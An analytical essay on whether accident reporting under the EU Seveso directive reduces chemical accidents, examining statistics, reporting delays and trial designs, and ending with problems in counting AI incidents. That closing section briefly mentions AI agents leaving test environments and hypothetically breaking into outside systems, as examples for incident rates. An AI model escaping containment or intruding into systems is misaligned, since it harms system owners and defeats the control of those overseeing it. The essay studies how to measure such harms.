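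In its 2025 report, the European Commission states that the EU averaged fewer than 30 major accidents a year from 2005 to 2022, and only 22 a year from 2019 to 2022. The figure of 22 is correct only if near misses are counted, and the same is true of the "under 22" that the European Commission (2025) announced to the public. Major accidents alone averaged 15.5 a year over those four years.

The correction makes the fall look even larger, but many reports were still unfinished, and late reports can create a fall where none exists. Suppose there were exactly 30 major accidents every year, and fewer of the recent reports were ready when officials counted them:

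| Year | Accidents | Share published | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| 2020 | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| 2021 | 30 | 60% | 18 |
| 2022 | 30 | 20% | 6 |

The published average would be about 19 a year, more than a third too low, although nothing had changed at the sites.

The actual counts were 16, 16, 24 and 6. Reporting delays explain the last count well, but not the low counts for 2019 and 2020, because those reports had more time to appear than the 2021 reports. Part of the fall may therefore reflect fewer accidents, or some countries may never have filed their reports.

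Older official figures do not settle the matter. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) counted 421 major accidents from 2000 to 2014, and later publications give quite different averages:

| Source | Years covered | Major accidents | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2017 | 2000–2014 | 421 | 28 |
| European Commission, 2021 | 2000–2018 | 442 | 23 |
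| Wood, including unpublished reports | 2014–2018 | Not stated | 33 |
| European Commission, 2025 | 2019–2022 | 62 | 15.5 |

If the totals from 2017 and 2021 were both complete, there would have been only 21 major accidents from 2015 to 2018, or about five a year. Wood's average of 33 makes that very unlikely. The European Commission warned in 2021 that the data for 2016 to 2018 were probably incomplete.

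A fairer comparison would count each period's accidents after the same delay. The 2021 and 2025 reports each appeared almost three years after the period they covered. On that basis, major accidents rose from about 21 in 2015–2018 to 62 in 2019–2022. This apparent tripling comes from the same kind of official figures as the fall, and it is not credible either, partly because officials may have revised the older years between reports.

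### Deaths

Deaths should be a more reliable measure. *Challenges and opportunities for assessing global progress in reducing chemical accident risks*, by Wood and Fabbri (2019) of the Joint Research Centre, notes that accident databases record deaths much more consistently than environmental or economic damage.

Accidents killed 125 people from 2000 to 2003, or about 31 a year, and 95 from 2004 to 2014, or about nine a year, according to yearly figures that the European Commission published in 2017. This is a large improvement, but a few disasters caused many of the early deaths. The fireworks explosion at Enschede probably accounts for 22 of the 30 deaths in 2000.

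For 2019 to 2022, the European Commission's text and chart give different totals for both deaths (40 or 24) and injuries (155 or 96). A total of 40 deaths would average ten a year, slightly more than in 2004–2014, while 24 would average six, clearly fewer. The Commission's claim that accidents now have less impact therefore depends partly on which total is right.

The two totals may not cover the same events. The chart's title refers to major accidents, while the text refers to "reported incidents", so the text's total might include near misses. But Annex VI makes an accident reportable if a dangerous substance causes even one death, so near misses should add few deaths, if any.

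The chart also shows no deaths in 2021, but Wood lists seven that year at Leverkusen in Germany and one at a pulp plant in Hallein, Austria. The Commission, quoted in AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*, cites the Leverkusen explosion as a reason for "constant oversight", so it evidently regards the accident as relevant to the directive. The chart most likely omits these deaths because the reports were still unpublished.

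The death count for 2014 also seems to have risen after it was first published. In 2017 the official figure for that year was seven deaths, fewer than in 2013, but by 2021 the European Commission was describing 2014 and 2015 as years with far more deaths than the most recent ones.

### Accidents per site

Dividing accidents by the number of sites adjusts for growth in the industry. From 2019 to 2022, there were 1.4 published major accidents a year per 1,000 sites, or 2.0 including near misses.

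Over a longer period, the rate of major accidents seems to have fallen. The number of upper-tier sites in the EU, those with the largest quantities of dangerous substances, rose from 3,278 in 2002 to 5,018 in 2014. According to the European Commission, the number of major accidents stayed fairly stable, and about 70% of them happened at upper-tier sites. That is roughly 20 accidents a year at these sites, so the annual rate would have dropped from 6.0 to 3.9 per 1,000 upper-tier sites.

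But the number of sites can rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Between 2011 and 2014 it grew by 983 across the EU, and Germany alone added 859. The Commission could not tell whether this was due to economic growth, better implementation of the directive or stricter classification of substances. If German officials had begun to count hundreds of warehouses that rarely have accidents, the accident rate would have fallen without any site becoming safer.

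Changes in EU membership also affect the number of accidents. Britain had 8% of the sites in 2018, so its departure would have lowered the number even if nothing changed at the remaining sites. Enlargement had the opposite effect. Wood and Fabbri calculate that the average since 1994 is 31 major accidents a year, or 27 without the 13 countries that joined from 2004 onwards.

The number of sites is also a crude measure of exposure, because a large refinery and a small fuel depot each count as one. Hours of operation or tonnes processed would be better measures, but the Commission's reports do not include them.

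### Accidents missing from the database

There seems to be no published estimate of how many major accidents never reach eMARS. Outsiders cannot easily check which countries underreport, because the public records leave out where each accident happened.

Even with the locations, a low count would prove little for a small country. At 1.4 accidents a year per 1,000 sites, a country with 100 sites would average about one every seven years and have a 57% chance of having none in four years. A country with 1,000 sites would average between five and six in four years, with a less than 1% chance of having none, so missing reports would be a plausible explanation for an empty record.

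Reporting of workplace accidents is very uneven across Europe. In 2019 countries recorded between 62 and 3,425 non-fatal accidents per 100,000 workers, according to EUROGIP's *Very different levels of reporting of occupational injuries in Europe*. EUROGIP estimates that the share of accidents that go unreported ranges from under 10% to almost 100%. One of its methods estimates the number of non-fatal accidents from the number of deaths, which are harder to hide. This method would not work for eMARS, because most countries have too few deaths at hazardous sites.

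Comparing eMARS with a separate list would work better. Suppose eMARS contained 60 major accidents, a search of news and court records found 50, and 40 appeared in both. eMARS would have included 80% of the accidents found by the search. If it included the same share of all major accidents, the total would be about 75, and eMARS would be missing 15. The number missing would probably be higher, because big accidents are more likely to appear in both lists.

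The Major Accident Hazards Bureau's database of chemical accidents in the news already contains much of the material for such a comparison. The database also includes small leaks and transport accidents, so someone would first have to pick out the events at Seveso sites that met the Annex VI criteria.

### Reporting and the other safety rules

Even a well-measured fall in accidents would not show that reporting had caused it. The directive also requires safety reports, emergency plans and inspections, and some of these improved over the same years. Authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once in 2009–2011 and 86% in 2012–2014. Companies were also automating their controls, hiring more contractors and adopting new fuels.

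The European Commission has become more confident about the directive's effect, but the evidence has improved little, and its earlier caution seems better justified. In 2017 it wrote that the number of accidents was not significant by itself, and that there were too few comparable accidents to draw sound conclusions. In 2025 it called its data "evidence that the Seveso III Directive significantly contributes" to a low frequency of accidents.

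The 2017 report also found no evidence that countries with gaps in their inspections or emergency planning had more major accidents. The gaps may not have mattered, but it is at least as likely that the numbers were too small to reveal a difference.

The effect of reporting is particularly hard to separate from the effects of the other rules because reporting helped to shape those rules, including the requirement for safety management systems. If those systems prevented accidents, reporting was partly responsible. A study that simply compared the effects of different rules would miss this.

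Following a single lesson can be more informative than looking at totals. During the Covid-19 pandemic, oxygen used to treat patients fed fires in hospitals. The bureau published a bulletin on the danger in January 2021. Wood counts 18 more fires in the following months, 11 of them fatal. In April the World Health Organization added advice on oxygen to its guidance and training, which Wood attributes to the bureau's intervention. That change is an achievement, but nobody appears to have measured whether it reduced hospital fires.

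The Joint Research Centre writes that a better understanding of chemical accident risks has not necessarily significantly reduced disasters.

### A study that could isolate the effect

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of accident reporting under the Seveso rules. F-SEVESO's *Study of the effectiveness of the Seveso II Directive* (2008) examined how countries had put the directive into national law and how companies applied its main requirements. The consultancy Amec Foster Wheeler (2017) helped prepare for a later evaluation of Seveso III, including ways to compare the EU with other countries. Such comparisons would mostly test the rules as a whole.

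Member states will use a new form to report on how they implemented the directive from 2023 to 2026. The European Commission adopted it partly to assess accident prevention better, but its data also can't separate the effect of reporting from that of the other rules, because every member state applies both. The sixteen countries that were late in adopting Seveso III can't serve as a comparison group without a reporting duty, since Seveso II already required reporting.

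A randomised trial could at least test the published lessons. The bureau could send a new bulletin and checklist to half of the sites, chosen at random, and to the rest two years later. However, major accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of the result. There are about 15.5 a year across all sites. Even if the bulletin prevented 20% of them at the sites that received it, which would be a very large effect, the two halves would differ by only about 1.5 accidents a year. The trial would need more than 40 years to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

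Inspectors could instead check whether sites had the fault that the bulletin described. If 30% of sites normally had it and the bulletin reduced this to 24%, about 850 sites in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The inspectors should not know which sites had received the bulletin. Wood and Fabbri list measures that would suit such a trial, including how many safety barriers fail when tested and how often companies postpone maintenance on critical equipment.

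This trial would show whether lessons from other companies' accidents change what companies do, which accident totals cannot show. It would not test the duty to report, and its results would be evidence about safety only if fixing the fault prevents accidents.

### Counting AI incidents

Late reports make recent chemical accident counts too low, whereas counts of AI incidents based on news stories can rise because journalists cover AI more. The OECD's AI incident monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's page listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026 and 19,660 on 5 December, an increase of 725 in 25 days. That is about 870 a month, more than two and a half times the 2025 pace.

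Harm from AI may well have grown over that time, but not necessarily by that much. The entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* for early December 2026 show why:

- Two entries dated 4 December describe what is evidently the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which investors' fears about AI and encryption had set off.
- Warnings about AI from Bill Gates, the head of Britain's MI6 and an investor in Anthropic each count as a hazard.
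- A South Korean student who cheated in school exams is one entry. So is AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year.

The monitor's method contributes to some of this. The OECD explains that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a long investigation can therefore produce several entries. In November 2024, the OECD also began using language models to classify events, and it is still reclassifying older ones. Until it finishes, comparisons between events before and after that date are unreliable.

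The OECD's own analyses are more careful than a reading of the raw total alone. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts themes by whether their share of coverage is increasing, intermittent or declining. The OECD describes these as patterns in media coverage, and a declining share does not mean fewer incidents. If total incidents rise from 100 to 200 while privacy's share falls from 20% to 15%, privacy incidents still rise from 20 to 30.

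Dividing incidents by all AI-related news events removes some of the effect of growing attention. In a January 2026 presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI news events was stable. By December, the monitor's website stated that this share had fallen. Neither result shows that AI became safer, because more stories about company profits would lower the share without preventing any harm.

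Other collections have related problems. The AI Incident Database (2026) acknowledges that its figures reflect how prominently the press covers deepfake scams, and stresses the importance of non-English reporting to its record. TIME reports that researchers are working with the database on ways to interpret such noisy data, using techniques from disease surveillance.

A better rate would compare harm with how much people use AI. No single measure of use suits every kind of harm:

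| Harm | Possible measure of use | Who has the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leaving a test environment | Hours that agents run in tests | Developers |
| Dangerous medical advice | Conversations about health | Chatbot companies, if they classify private chats |
| Unfair rejection of job applicants | Applicants screened | Employers and software companies |
| Fraud with cloned voices | None obvious | Criminals do not publish theirs |

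Even with good figures, the incident rate and the total number of incidents can move in opposite directions. Suppose AI agents broke into twice as many outside systems as the year before but ran for ten times as many hours. The number of intrusions per hour would fall by 80%. A developer needs the rate to judge whether its safeguards have improved, but a government deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total.
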